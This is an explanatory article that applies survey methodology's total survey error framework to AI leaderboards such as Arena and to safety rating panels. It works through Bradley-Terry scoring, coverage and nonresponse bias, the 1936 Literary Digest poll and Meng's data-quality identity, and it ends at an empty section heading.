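# Total survey error in crowdsourced human evaluations of AI models

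## How human votes and ratings of AI models are collected and scored

A language model is an AI system that answers written requests, called prompts, with text. Many of the qualities people want in those answers, such as helpfulness or good sense about danger, can't be checked against an answer key, so developers and researchers ask people to judge them. On public leaderboards, volunteers compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. On safety rating panels, recruited raters label a model's answers as safe or unsafe, or by degree of harm.

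Evaluations that collect human votes or ratings of AI models are, in effect, surveys. They collect some people's judgements on some prompts and produce a number that readers generalize to many more people and prompts. Survey researchers call the full difference between such a number and the true value total survey error. Its sources include people the survey could not reach, people who declined to answer, and questions that elicited something other than the intended judgement. Knowing how votes and ratings are produced helps in finding these errors in an evaluation of AI models.

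### A battle on Arena

The largest public voting site for AI models is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Its basic unit is the battle, which consists of a prompt, two anonymous answers and the visitor's vote, if they cast one.

Arena's *How It Works* describes a process in which a visitor types a request, two anonymous models each write an answer, and the visitor picks one. The visitor can send follow-up prompts before voting, and the same two models will answer them, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Instead of picking a winner, the visitor can call a tie or reject both answers as bad. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for 128,287 of these comparisons among 53 models, lists ties and rejections of both answers alongside wins and losses.

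The models' names appear only after the vote. The site then draws a new anonymous pair, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Arena's *FAQ* sets no limit on the number of prompts or votes from one person. Some of the models are unreleased and appear under codenames. Companies enter them for testing before deciding what to publish.

Arena counts only votes that visitors cast while the models are still anonymous. In a separate mode, people choose two named models and compare them side by side, and those votes don't count towards the ranking. A third mode, direct chat, was for a long time a conversation with one model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in March 2026 the company began turning 10% of direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and that on May 12 it began counting the resulting votes. These battles start partway through a conversation and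 tend to involve longer queries, harder prompts and coding. Arena discards battles in which the visitor skips the vote, so every vote it counts from them is for either A or B.

In an Arena battle, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes that different pairs of models hardly ever get the same prompt. Two models with similar scores have therefore mostly answered different questions from different people.

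### From votes to scores

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Each AI model gets a positive number as its strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An AI model twice as strong as its opponent should win two battles out of three.

Leaderboards print these strengths on the scale of the Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings. On that scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With R for the score, the formula becomes:

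P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A model that leads by 100 points has a 64% chance, and one that leads by 200 has a 76% chance. When the scores are close, each additional point raises a model's chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points.

A computer finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, if A wins 600 of 1,000 decisive votes, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in its favor, which gives it a lead of about 70 points. With more models, the odds multiply. If A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 70, A should beat C in about 69% of battles, even if A and C have never been compared directly. The method needs to make such indirect comparisons because direct votes are spread thinly across pairs of models. On November 22, 2026, the text table of Arena (2026) was based on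 9,241,799 votes for 427 models. That many models make 90,951 possible pairs, so the average pair would have about a hundred battles, and many old models were removed from the site before the newest were added. The method also assumes that one number per model is enough. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern.

Chess federations usually update a player's Elo rating after each game or event, so the order of games affects the rating. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model uses all the votes at once. The model can also include extra terms, which Arena uses for style control: it estimates how much an answer's length and formatting sway voters, then subtracts that effect. The company, also known as LMArena, has released its scoring code as open source under the name *Arena-Rank*.

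The basic formula doesn't account for ties, so whoever scores the votes must decide how much a tie counts. The Stanford AIMS Lab codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss or a rejection of both answers as 0.

Scores at the top of recent rankings differ little. The September 7 issue of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest of the Arena rankings, listed two Anthropic models at the top of the text ranking, with Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ±5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 ±4. Under the formula, a two-point lead means the first model should win about 50.3% of decisive votes between them. By late November, three Google models had moved to the top. The scores, margins and vote counts in the table below come from the November 30 issue of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026); the last column is calculated with the formula.

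| Rank | Model (company) | Score | Votes | Leader's expected share of decisive votes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 | 53.3% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 53.7% |
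| 22 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 1488 ±4 | 45,111 | 55.6% |

The leader should still lose about 44 of every 100 decisive votes against the model in 22nd place. The gap between first and second place is smaller than the leader's margin of error, and IT之家 advises readers to treat such gaps as ties. Differences are clearer far down the table. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with a score of 1305, should lose to the leader about 78% of the time.

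Scores can be compared directly only within one leaderboard, because adding the same number to every score on it would not change its predictions. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 1527 on the text leaderboard and 1769 on the one for building web pages, but this does not show that it is better at building web pages than at conversation. Gaps between models are easier to compare across leaderboards. On the web leaderboard, the top model is 77 points ahead of the tenth and should beat it in about 61% of decisive votes, compared with 54% for the same two ranks on the text leaderboard. Voters seem to find the best models easier to tell apart when they can look at a finished page.

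### A safety rating panel

A leaderboard vote shows which of two answers a visitor preferred, but not whether either answer was harmful. To measure how often a model gives harmful answers, a developer needs each answer judged separately, and usually pays people to do this.

Procedures vary a good deal between organisations, but typically the developer, or a firm working for it, recruits a panel of raters through a staffing agency or an online work platform and tests them on sample cases. Some panels take only specialists, such as doctors for medical answers. Others fill quotas by age, sex or country, because people from different groups may see harm differently. Raters work through a queue of items, each either a prompt with the model's answer or a whole conversation. They do not write the prompts and normally are not shown the model's name. Many of the prompts are written to draw out harmful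 answers. Written guidelines define what counts as harmful, such as instructions for violence, encouragement of self-harm or abuse of an ethnic group.

The rater picks a label for each item. The simplest scale offers "safe" and "unsafe", often with "unsure" as a third option, while longer scales range from no harm to severe harm. Several people usually label the same item without seeing one another's answers, and a rule then combines their labels into one verdict.

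The rule for combining ratings can change the verdict. Suppose five raters read an answer about mixing household cleaners, and two of them mark it unsafe. The answer counts as safe under a majority rule, but unsafe under a cautious rule that requires only one "unsafe" vote. If the votes are averaged, with "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0, the score is 0.4, and the verdict depends on the developer's threshold. Some developers send split cases to a senior reviewer instead.

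A model's result is generally the share of its answers judged "unsafe" after the labels for each answer are combined. Suppose 1,000 answers get five labels each, and 20 of them get at least three "unsafe" labels while another 60 get one or two. The same labels then give a rate of 2% under the majority rule and 8% under the cautious rule, which counts an answer as unsafe if it has even one "unsafe" label.

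Before paid judges of this kind evaluated AI models, they supplied data for training them. Researchers first used human preferences to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and later to train programs that summarise text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to a general language model, GPT-3. The company used a screening test to choose 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts and then ranked several machine-written answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second program, a reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. They then produced InstructGPT by adjusting GPT-3 so that its answers earned high predicted rewards.

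The labellers also judged the finished InstructGPT model. They preferred its answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points, and even preferred those of a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. The safety tests used both human raters and automatic scoring. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.

Many of the people who judged InstructGPT had also helped train it, so the model may have learned only the tastes of 40 contractors. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with labellers who had produced no training data, and found that they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is some reassurance, although the second group also worked for OpenAI. The paper describes the training target as the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and the researchers, and not human values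 at large. The prompts were also a selective sample, since most came from people trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, with a cap of 200 per user. Nearly half asked the model to generate text of some kind.

### What Arena has become

Arena began a year after that paper, as an academic project. The research group LMSYS built the site with the Sky Computing Lab at the University of California, Berkeley. It launched in May 2023 and had collected more than 800,000 votes on over 90 models by March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024). The project became a company in 2025 and took the name Arena in 2026 (AI Engineer, *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*). Two of its founders, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, run it as chief executive and chief technology officer.

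The platform has grown rapidly since then. In January 2026 a company press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. By mid-2026 Arena claimed over 10 million monthly visitors, more than 700 million conversations and more than 82 million votes in *$100M in eight months*. The vote count covers the whole platform, including image and video models, and is about nine times the number of votes behind the text table. It is hard to reconcile with *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), which puts the number of side-by-side comparisons at just over 10 million.

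Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. It ranks them largely by what users do rather than how they vote, for example whether they download the finished file or have to correct the agent.

The scores can affect both investment and model development. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote in April 2025, when most people still saw the site as a university project, that investors were in effect judging billions of dollars of investment by the scores (Willison, 2025). In a greeting to voters, LMArena says their preferences have already changed how laboratories train models and which ones they release. This is the company's description of its own importance, but it does pass some of the votes and conversations on to developers, who can use them to build the next model.

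Arena earns part of its income from the laboratories whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it began to sell AI Evaluations, a service that gives businesses and AI laboratories detailed analyses of how Arena's users judge their models. Constantin reported in June 2026 that the service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year), and that the chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on use and does not recur automatically.

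## The total survey error framework and what a leaderboard is meant to estimate

Each Arena score has a margin of error, such as ±4 points, that shows how far the score might move if the site collected the same number of votes again in the same way. The margin leaves out any error that would recur every time, such as the effect of visitors whose tastes differ from those of other AI users. Survey researchers have long known about this problem. *Total Survey Error in Practice* (Biemer, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2017) warns that margins of error are too small when they ignore major sources of total survey error.

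### Origins

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the theory of probability samples, in which every member of a population has a known chance of selection. The theory shows how much an estimate is likely to differ from the true value because researchers asked only some people. *Total Error* (Lyberg, 2019) points out that the theory assumes all other errors are very small. Statisticians doubted this assumption early on, but they first wanted to get probability sampling accepted.

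Ten years after Neyman's paper, W. Edwards Deming listed 13 factors that affect the usefulness of a survey and warned against concentrating on only one or two. The list included nonresponse, interviewer effects, processing mistakes and wrong weights, but not the error from missing people the survey could not reach. In the 1960s Morris Hansen and colleagues proposed that survey designers first make every bias as small as possible and then choose the design with the lowest variance. The variance, which is fairly easy to calculate, would then be close to the total error.

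The other errors have proved harder to measure than to list. In their 2010 review, *Total survey error*, Robert Groves and Lars Lyberg call the framework the central organizing structure of survey methodology, but concede that most surveys never carry out the costly studies needed to estimate each part of the error. They argue that the framework's lasting value is at the design stage, when planners can still balance costs against errors. Groves and Little (2011), in *2011 Hansen Lecture*, added that the framework leaves out what survey users mean by quality.

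### The two chains

The best-known version of the total survey error framework, from the textbook *Survey Methodology* by Groves and colleagues, describes two sequences of steps that lead to the published number. One runs from the target population to the people who answer, and the other from a concept to the recorded answer.

Researchers might sample from a list of telephone numbers to estimate how many adults in a country have no health insurance. The list leaves out adults without a telephone, which causes coverage error. The researchers call only some of the numbers, which causes sampling error. Some people refuse to take part, and if they are more or less likely to be insured than those who answer, this causes nonresponse error. The researchers may then give more weight to groups that are underrepresented among the respondents, and poorly chosen weights add adjustment error.

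The other chain starts with the concept of being uninsured. If researchers want to know who lacked insurance at any time in the past year but ask only about today, they make a specification error. A respondent who misunderstands the question, forgets, or conceals the truth adds measurement error. A clerk who enters a "no" as a "yes" adds processing error.

The same links exist in votes and ratings of AI models, although what happens at each one is different.

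| Link in the chain | Error | On a leaderboard | On a safety rating panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population → people within reach | Coverage | Many AI users have never heard of the site | The staffing agency has no workers in some countries |
| People within reach → sample | Sampling | The site records a limited number of battles | The developer pays for a few raters and a limited set of items |
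| Sample → respondents | Nonresponse | Visitors read two answers and leave without voting | Invited raters decline, or quit over distressing material |
| Respondents → weighted result | Adjustment | Weights give some groups of voters too much influence | Weights for age and sex miss the traits that shape views of harm |
| Concept → question | Specification | "Which is better?" stands in for lasting usefulness | The guidelines define harm more narrowly than the public does |
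| Question → answer | Measurement | A voter picks the longer answer without checking it | A tired rater marks a borderline answer as safe |
| Answer → published data | Processing | A filter removes genuine votes | Staff apply the wrong threshold to split ratings |

The errors in the first three rows of the table are hard to tell apart on a leaderboard. A pollster knows which numbers the interviewers called and who refused. Arena invites nobody, so an AI user who never votes might not know the site, might know it and stay away, or might use it without voting. Lyberg describes a newer scheme by Paul Biemer that suits such data better because it groups all the errors about who takes part under one heading, sample recruitment error.

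### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework*, part of a textbook on social research, explains bias and variance by imagining that researchers run the same survey 1,000 times. Bias is the distance between the average of the 1,000 results and the truth. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. The usual measure of total error combines the two:

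Mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose that 48% of AI users would prefer model A to model B. A leaderboard collects a million votes, but on average 53% of its visitors choose A. With so many votes, the standard error is only 0.05 percentage points. The bias is 5 points, so the mean squared error is 5² + 0.05², or just over 25. A researcher then surveys 400 people drawn at random from all AI users, and everyone answers. This survey has no bias and a standard error of 2.5 points, so its mean squared error is 6.25.

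The leaderboard puts the wrong model ahead practically every time, and the small survey does so about one time in five. Even a random sample of 100 people would be as accurate as the million votes. On the Elo scale, the leaderboard would put A about 21 points ahead when A should be 14 points behind. That 35-point error is almost as large as the gap between first and 22nd place in Arena's text ranking of late November 2026.

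Lyberg splits the formula further, with a separate bias term for each source of error. The formula squares the sum of these biases, so biases of +3 and −3 points cancel out, while two biases of +3 points contribute 36 to the mean squared error rather than 18. In Lyberg's assessment of a typical survey, sampling is the only source with a low risk of bias, while coverage, nonresponse, measurement, processing and modelling all have a high risk.

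More votes reduce sampling variance but not these biases. Arena tells visitors that their votes make the leaderboard more "reliable and representative". Extra votes do make it more reliable, in that the scores vary less, but if they come from the same sort of people as before, they don't make it more representative of the population.

A bias that favors all models equally does not affect a ranking, because it cancels out when voters compare two models. It does affect safety panels, which report absolute rates. If raters overlook a quarter of the harmful answers from every model, the panel reports a true rate of 4% as 3%, even though the order of the models stays correct.

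Reducing one error can increase another. For example, Biemer and colleagues note that efforts to reduce nonresponse can lead to worse answers. Arena may face this trade-off when it turns direct chats into battles, because it then collects votes from people who did not come to compare models, some of whom may judge less carefully.

### Online traces and labelled data

Researchers adapted the framework to similar kinds of data before anyone applied it to leaderboards. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) extended it to digital traces, which are the posts, likes and clicks that people leave online without being prompted by a researcher. The platform takes the place of the telephone list, and the mismatch between its users and the target population is called platform coverage error. Platform affordances error arises because the site's design shapes what people do there, as when a character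 limit changes how they write. Other errors enter when researchers choose which traces to study. For example, a search for "Trump" to measure interest in the president also finds people asking about trump cards, and it misses those who typed "the president".

A vote on Arena is like a poll answer because the site asks everyone the same question, but it is also like a digital trace because nobody selects the voters and they bring their own prompts. Sen and colleagues warn that when traces aren't linked to user accounts, researchers cannot treat them as independent contributions from an equal number of people. This matters on Arena, where one person may vote any number of times. Arena's ranking of agents relies on traces more directly, since it counts actions such as downloading a file. People may download a file because they like it or because they need to open it to judge its quality.

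Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, applied survey methods to the labels that people attach to data for AI systems. They argue that surveys and labelling both need answers that capture what people really think, and participants who represent the judgements of the relevant population. Selection bias arises when the traits that make people likely to take part also affect their answers. In one of the paper's examples, a keen cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes may be more willing to label photos of possible violations, and more likely to see a violation where others see none. A similar bias could affect a leaderboard if programmers visit more often than other people and prefer a different kind of answer.

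Findings about questionnaires seem to carry over to labelling. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which labellers marked tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Labellers who saw the two questions on separate screens found more of both than those who saw them together. A later course by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, gives results for five versions of the task. The share of tweets marked offensive ran from 52% to 59%, and the share marked as hate speech from 27% to 34%, so task design alone can evidently move a result by several points.

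The 2024 paper is mostly about training data. It notes that surveys estimate what share of a population holds some view, while developers collect training labels so that a model can learn patterns and apply them to new cases. Leaderboards and safety panels also try to estimate such a share, or something close to it, so the comparison with surveys fits evaluation better than training. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adapts the name "total survey error" for its method, Total Evaluation Error, which covers the consistency of automated evaluations but not whether their verdicts are correct.

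### Three target populations

Everyone in an opinion poll normally answers the same questions, so the main task is to represent one population of people. For labelling, Eckman and colleagues separately ask in their course which items people label and which are missing. A leaderboard must represent prompts as well as people, and it also requires selecting models.

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, so the mix of prompts depends on who visits. If the site attracts more programmers, it gets both more programmers' opinions and more questions about code. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) argues that a single ranking averages over many users and prompts and gives only a coarse picture. It describes a system that predicts a separate ranking for each prompt.

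The developer of a safety panel chooses raters and prompts separately, so one sample can be good and the other poor. Even a panel that perfectly represents the public would overstate the rate of harm in everyday use if all its prompts came from people trying to break the model. The same prompts might suit a study of deliberate misuse very well.

Arena chooses the models. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, only publicly available models and some that are about to be released can appear on the leaderboard. Arena may retire older models, and it often shows new and leading ones more frequently than others. It says it reweights the votes so that how often a model appears doesn't bias the scores.

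*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) formally defines what a leaderboard score could mean. Its target is the set of Bradley-Terry scores that best fit a fixed population of prompts and human preferences, with every pair of models weighted equally. This target stays the same when the platform changes how often two models meet, but it depends on which models are included, because one score per model cannot capture every pattern of wins.

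Suppose models A and B each win half of their battles against each other, and a third model, C, loses 80% of its battles against A and 70% against B. With only A and B on the site, their scores are equal. Once C joins and each pair counts equally, the best-fitting scores put A about 25 points ahead of B, even though the votes between A and B have not changed. Reweighting can correct for how often C appears, but someone still has to decide whether to include C in the comparison.

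### Why the estimand comes first

An estimand is the quantity that an evaluation tries to estimate. Bias is the distance from that quantity, so we can't work out the bias of a leaderboard score without first naming the estimand. Eckman and colleagues say in a footnote that they leave open whether the relevant population is the people who regularly use AI models or everyone the models affect. A leaderboard's estimand has to specify this population, which prompts, models and dates count, and whether each person or each prompt gets equal weight. If each prompt gets equal weight, someone who sends a hundred prompts a day has a hundred times the influence of someone who sends one.

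An invented example shows how much a model's ranking can depend on which users and prompts a leaderboard is meant to represent. Ordinary users prefer model A to model B on 58% of everyday prompts but only 42% of technical ones. Experts, who notice more of A's mistakes, prefer it on 35% of hard technical tasks. If the leaderboard's visitors are ordinary users, and 40% of their prompts are everyday and 60% technical, A wins 48.4% of the votes.

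| Estimand: share who prefer A | Prompts in the target population | True value | Bias of the leaderboard's 48.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI users | 80% everyday, 20% technical | 54.8% | −6.4 points |
| A software firm's own users | 40% everyday, 60% technical | 48.4% | none |
| Experts on hard tasks | all hard and technical | 35% | +13.4 points |

The software firm can rely on the result as it stands. A company that wants to please the general public would choose the wrong model, and a research laboratory would choose the right model but badly underestimate its lead.

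Evidence that votes are sound also applies to only some estimands. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site, reported that the site's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This suggests that the votes reflect what experts think of answers to that kind of prompt. It is much weaker evidence of the preferences of AI users in general, who might disagree with both the voters and the experts or bring different prompts.

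### Objections to treating votes as a survey

Election results show within days how wrong the polls were, but leaderboards have no equivalent check. Evaluators could still estimate parts of a leaderboard's total error, as researchers do for surveys of health, income or crime, which also have no election result to compare against. Those researchers compare answers with official records, interview the same people twice, or give random groups different versions of a question. An evaluator could likewise show voters the same two answers again after a month, or put a leaderboard's question to a random sample of AI users. These checks are imperfect, and Lyberg notes that basic reinterview schemes did not work as intended, but they can expose large errors. Leaderboards do not, however, face the public embarrassment that has repeatedly forced pollsters to investigate their methods.

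Another objection is that people may disagree for good reasons. If one voter wants a short answer and another a thorough one, neither is mistaken, and there may be no true value for an estimate to miss. Opinion polls routinely handle this by estimating the share of citizens who prefer each party. A poll can get that share wrong even though no fact settles which party a citizen ought to prefer. *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective* (Smith, 2011) makes a related distinction between errors and real differences in true values, which researchers using the framework sometimes lump together.

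The objection carries more weight for safety panels, because readers take "unsafe" to describe the answer and not the raters. Eckman and colleagues give the example of anti-gay tweets that a straight majority rates as safe, although the tweets harm gay people. A larger or more representative panel would only confirm the majority's view. The developer therefore has to decide whose judgement counts before anyone can measure error. It could, for instance, choose to estimate the share of gay people who find a tweet harmful. Some statistical models, such as those in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), allow each rater to have a separate true answer.

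A leaderboard's operators could also say that their rankings describe only the site's own visitors. Coverage error would then disappear, since everyone in the target population would by definition visit the site. The French government's arena comes close to this position. *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that its rankings depend on who visits, what they ask and who chooses to take part, and calls them indicative.

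In its greeting to voters, LMArena said it had designed the site to "reflect diverse, real-world use cases", and developers and investors use the scores to judge how models will do with people other than its visitors. Even estimating what the site's own visitors prefer leaves plenty of room for error. Visitors who vote may differ from those who don't, a few heavy voters may outweigh the rest, and a hurried vote may not reflect what the visitor would think after using the answer.

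## Coverage, self-selection and nonresponse

Arena's scores come from people who found the site, chose to use it and then chose to vote. An accountant who uses an AI model every day but has never heard of Arena has no chance of voting, so her absence adds to coverage error. A student who often visits Arena and reads both answers but never votes adds to nonresponse error. So does a programmer who votes when one answer is plainly better but skips the vote when both answers are long and would take her half an hour to check. Survey researchers call the programmer's case item nonresponse, because she leaves only some questions unanswered, and the student's case unit nonresponse, because he answers none.

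Self-selection means people decide for themselves whether to take part, so nobody knows their chance of inclusion. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) point out in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* that Arena's data reflect two such decisions, to visit the site and to vote. Arena has no list of the AI users who stayed away, so it can't compare them with those who came.

### The coverage bias formula

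Suppose a leaderboard can reach only some AI users. The true share who prefer model A is an average of the share among people within reach and the share among people left out, with each group weighted by its size. The leaderboard observes only the people within reach. Subtracting the true share from the observed one gives:

Coverage bias = share of people left out × (result among those within reach − result among those left out)

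Suppose 90% of AI users have never heard of the leaderboard. Among the 10% who might visit it, 55% prefer model A to model B, and among everyone else 50% do. The bias is 0.9 × (55 − 50) = 4.5 percentage points, so the leaderboard shows 55% when the true figure is 50.5%. On the Elo scale, it puts A 35 points ahead instead of 3.

If the leaderboard had reached 90% of AI users and missed 10%, the same difference in taste would have caused a bias of only half a point. But when a site misses nearly everyone, the bias is almost as large as the whole difference in taste between the users it reaches and those it misses. If a billion people use AI models, Arena's 10 million monthly visitors are 1% of them. Doubling the number of visitors would cut the share left out from 99% to 98%, and would reduce the bias by about a hundredth of its size, unless the new visitors had different tastes from the old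 ones.

A site that misses almost everyone still has no coverage bias if the people it misses have the same preferences as its users. Arena's votes give some reason to doubt that they do. Fradkin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 115,396 English-language battles. Voters cared most about accuracy on average, but they differed widely in how much weight they gave it and in how much they liked long answers and tables. For 53% of the simulated users, the best AI model was not the one that suited the average user best. The difference was probably slight for many of them, since giving each user a personal favorite won only 55% of comparisons against giving everyone the same model. The study shows that tastes vary enough for it to matter who votes, but it can't show how outsiders differ because it includes only people who voted on Arena.

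Researchers can sometimes correct for a group that is underrepresented in their data, but not for one that is absent. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a guide to software for weighting surveys, give the example of a study of North America that interviews people only in the United States. However much the researchers know about these respondents, they cannot weight the answers to represent Canadians.

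The same formula works for nonresponse, with the share who don't answer in place of the share left out. Suppose that other visitors skip hard comparisons, as the programmer does. They see 1,000 battles between models A and B, half of them easy to judge and half hard. If everyone voted, A would win 60% of the easy battles and 40% of the hard ones, so the two models would tie overall. But visitors vote in 90% of the easy battles and only 30% of the hard ones, so A wins 330 of 600 votes, or 55%. A would have won just 42.5% of the 400 battles without a vote, so the bias is 0.4 × (55 − 42.5) = 5 points. Voters who skip hard comparisons therefore favor models that do well on easy requests.

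### The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936

The most famous failure in polling involved both coverage and nonresponse, and people argued for decades about which contributed more to the error. The *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932 by mailing postcard ballots and counting those that came back. In 1936 it sent about 10 million. Lusinchi (2012) reports in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* that most of the addresses came from telephone directories and registers of car owners. Others came from club rosters, lists of registered voters, occupational records, and mail-order and city directories.

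Nearly 2.4 million people returned the *Literary Digest*'s ballots, a response rate of about 24%. A few days before the election, the magazine published the totals in *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936), describing them as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". The poll gave the Republican challenger, Alf Landon, 54% of the vote and President Franklin Roosevelt 41%, but Roosevelt won 61%. The poll missed Roosevelt's share by 20 points, whereas a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about 0.06 points.

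The usual explanation is that the mailing lists overrepresented people with telephones and cars, who during the Depression were mostly better off and leaned Republican. George Gallup, who had founded his own polling organization a year before the election, repeated this account throughout his career, and it passed into textbooks. Lusinchi notes that Gallup and his fellow pollsters stood to benefit from this account because they were selling a new method of choosing samples.

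The *Literary Digest* had evidence that pointed to nonresponse rather than coverage. In Chicago, Scranton and Allentown it had sent ballots to between a third and all of the registered voters, rich and poor, and the results matched its national figures. Only one in five of the Chicago voters had replied. The editors had noticed the problem in 1932, when they warned that in Massachusetts and Rhode Island the ballots had "somehow failed to come back in adequate quantity" from Democrats. They rightly expected Roosevelt to win both states despite their figures. In 1936 they thought their count for Landon in the same two states was too high but still expected him to carry them, and Roosevelt won both again.

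In May 1937, Gallup's organization added questions to a national survey at the request of Don Cahalan, a graduate student at the University of Iowa. The questions covered how people had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it back. Lusinchi reanalysed the answers and found that voters with telephones and cars had backed Roosevelt. He concluded that the forecast was wrong mainly because most of the people who didn't return their ballots supported Roosevelt.

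*Why the 1936 Literary Digest Poll Failed* (Squire, 1988), an earlier analysis of the same survey, gives figures for roughly dividing the error between nonresponse and the lists. Among people who said they had received a ballot, 55% had voted for Roosevelt. He had won 48% of those who sent it back and 69% of those who didn't, a difference of 21 points. Since 76% of the ballots never came back, the formula gives a nonresponse bias of 0.76 × 21, or about 16 of the 20 points, which leaves about 4 for the lists. The split is approximate because it depends on what people remembered half a year later. Those who said they had returned a ballot reported more support for Roosevelt than the actual ballots had shown, and some may have preferred to remember voting for the winner.

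If everyone on the lists had replied, the magazine would have named the right winner, though by too small a margin. According to research that Sarig and colleagues cite, people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to mail a card. A leaderboard could have the same problem if, for example, people who care strongly about some quality of an answer were the most willing to vote.

### Meng's identity

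The Digest's error came from a link between people's opinions and their willingness to answer. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, measures this link as a correlation and derives an exact formula for the resulting error.

Imagine a population in which everyone would, if asked, prefer either model A or model B. Let G be 1 for each person who prefers A and 0 for everyone else. Let R be 1 for each person who answers the survey and 0 for everyone else. The average of R over the whole population is f, the fraction who answer. Among those who answer, the share who prefer A is the average of R × G divided by f. The bias is that share minus the true one:

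bias = average(R × G) / f − average(G) = [average(R × G) − f × average(G)] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, a measure of how far the two move together. A covariance always equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), because R is either 0 or 1. Writing σ for the standard deviation of G gives:

bias = ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

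The correlation ρ is positive if people who prefer A are more likely to answer, and negative if they are less likely. The middle term shrinks as more of the population answers, and reaches zero when everyone does. The last term, σ, measures how divided the population is, from zero when everyone agrees to 0.5 when opinion is evenly split. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any survey, whether researchers chose the respondents or the respondents volunteered, as long as people's recorded answers are true.

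This bias divided by the standard error of a random sample of the same size is almost exactly ρ × √N, where N is the size of the whole population. In a random sample, ρ is typically around 1/√N, so the population's size cancels out, which is why a poll of 1,000 people works as well in a large country as in a small one. When people choose whether to take part, nothing keeps ρ that small, so self-selected data can mislead badly. For the 137 million Americans who voted in 2016, ρ would have to be about 0.00008 to match a random sample.

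The identity also gives an effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would be as accurate as the data in hand. A random sample of n people has a variance of about σ²/n. Setting this equal to the squared bias gives:

effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

If half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, answered a survey with a ρ of 0.05, their answers would give an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of 400.

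Meng estimated ρ for the 2016 presidential election from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey. He compared the unweighted answers of 35,829 respondents, whom public records confirmed as voters, with the official result in each state. On average, ρ was close to zero for Hillary Clinton's support and about −0.005 for Donald Trump's, for which it was negative in almost every state. Meng then supposed that all the campaign's polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With a ρ of −0.005, their combined answers would have been as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The margin of error would have been 5 percentage points, rather than the 0.06 points calculated from the apparent sample size.

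If 1% of voters answer and opinion is evenly split, a correlation as small as 0.005 means that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of everyone else, which made his supporters about a tenth less likely to take part. The state results also fit the formula's dependence on population. The error in Trump's share, relative to the usual standard error, grew with a state's turnout, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true result only in Washington, D.C., Hawaii and Vermont.

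The size of ρ can't come from the sample itself, because everyone in the sample answered. Meng needed the election result to calculate it.

### The vaccine surveys

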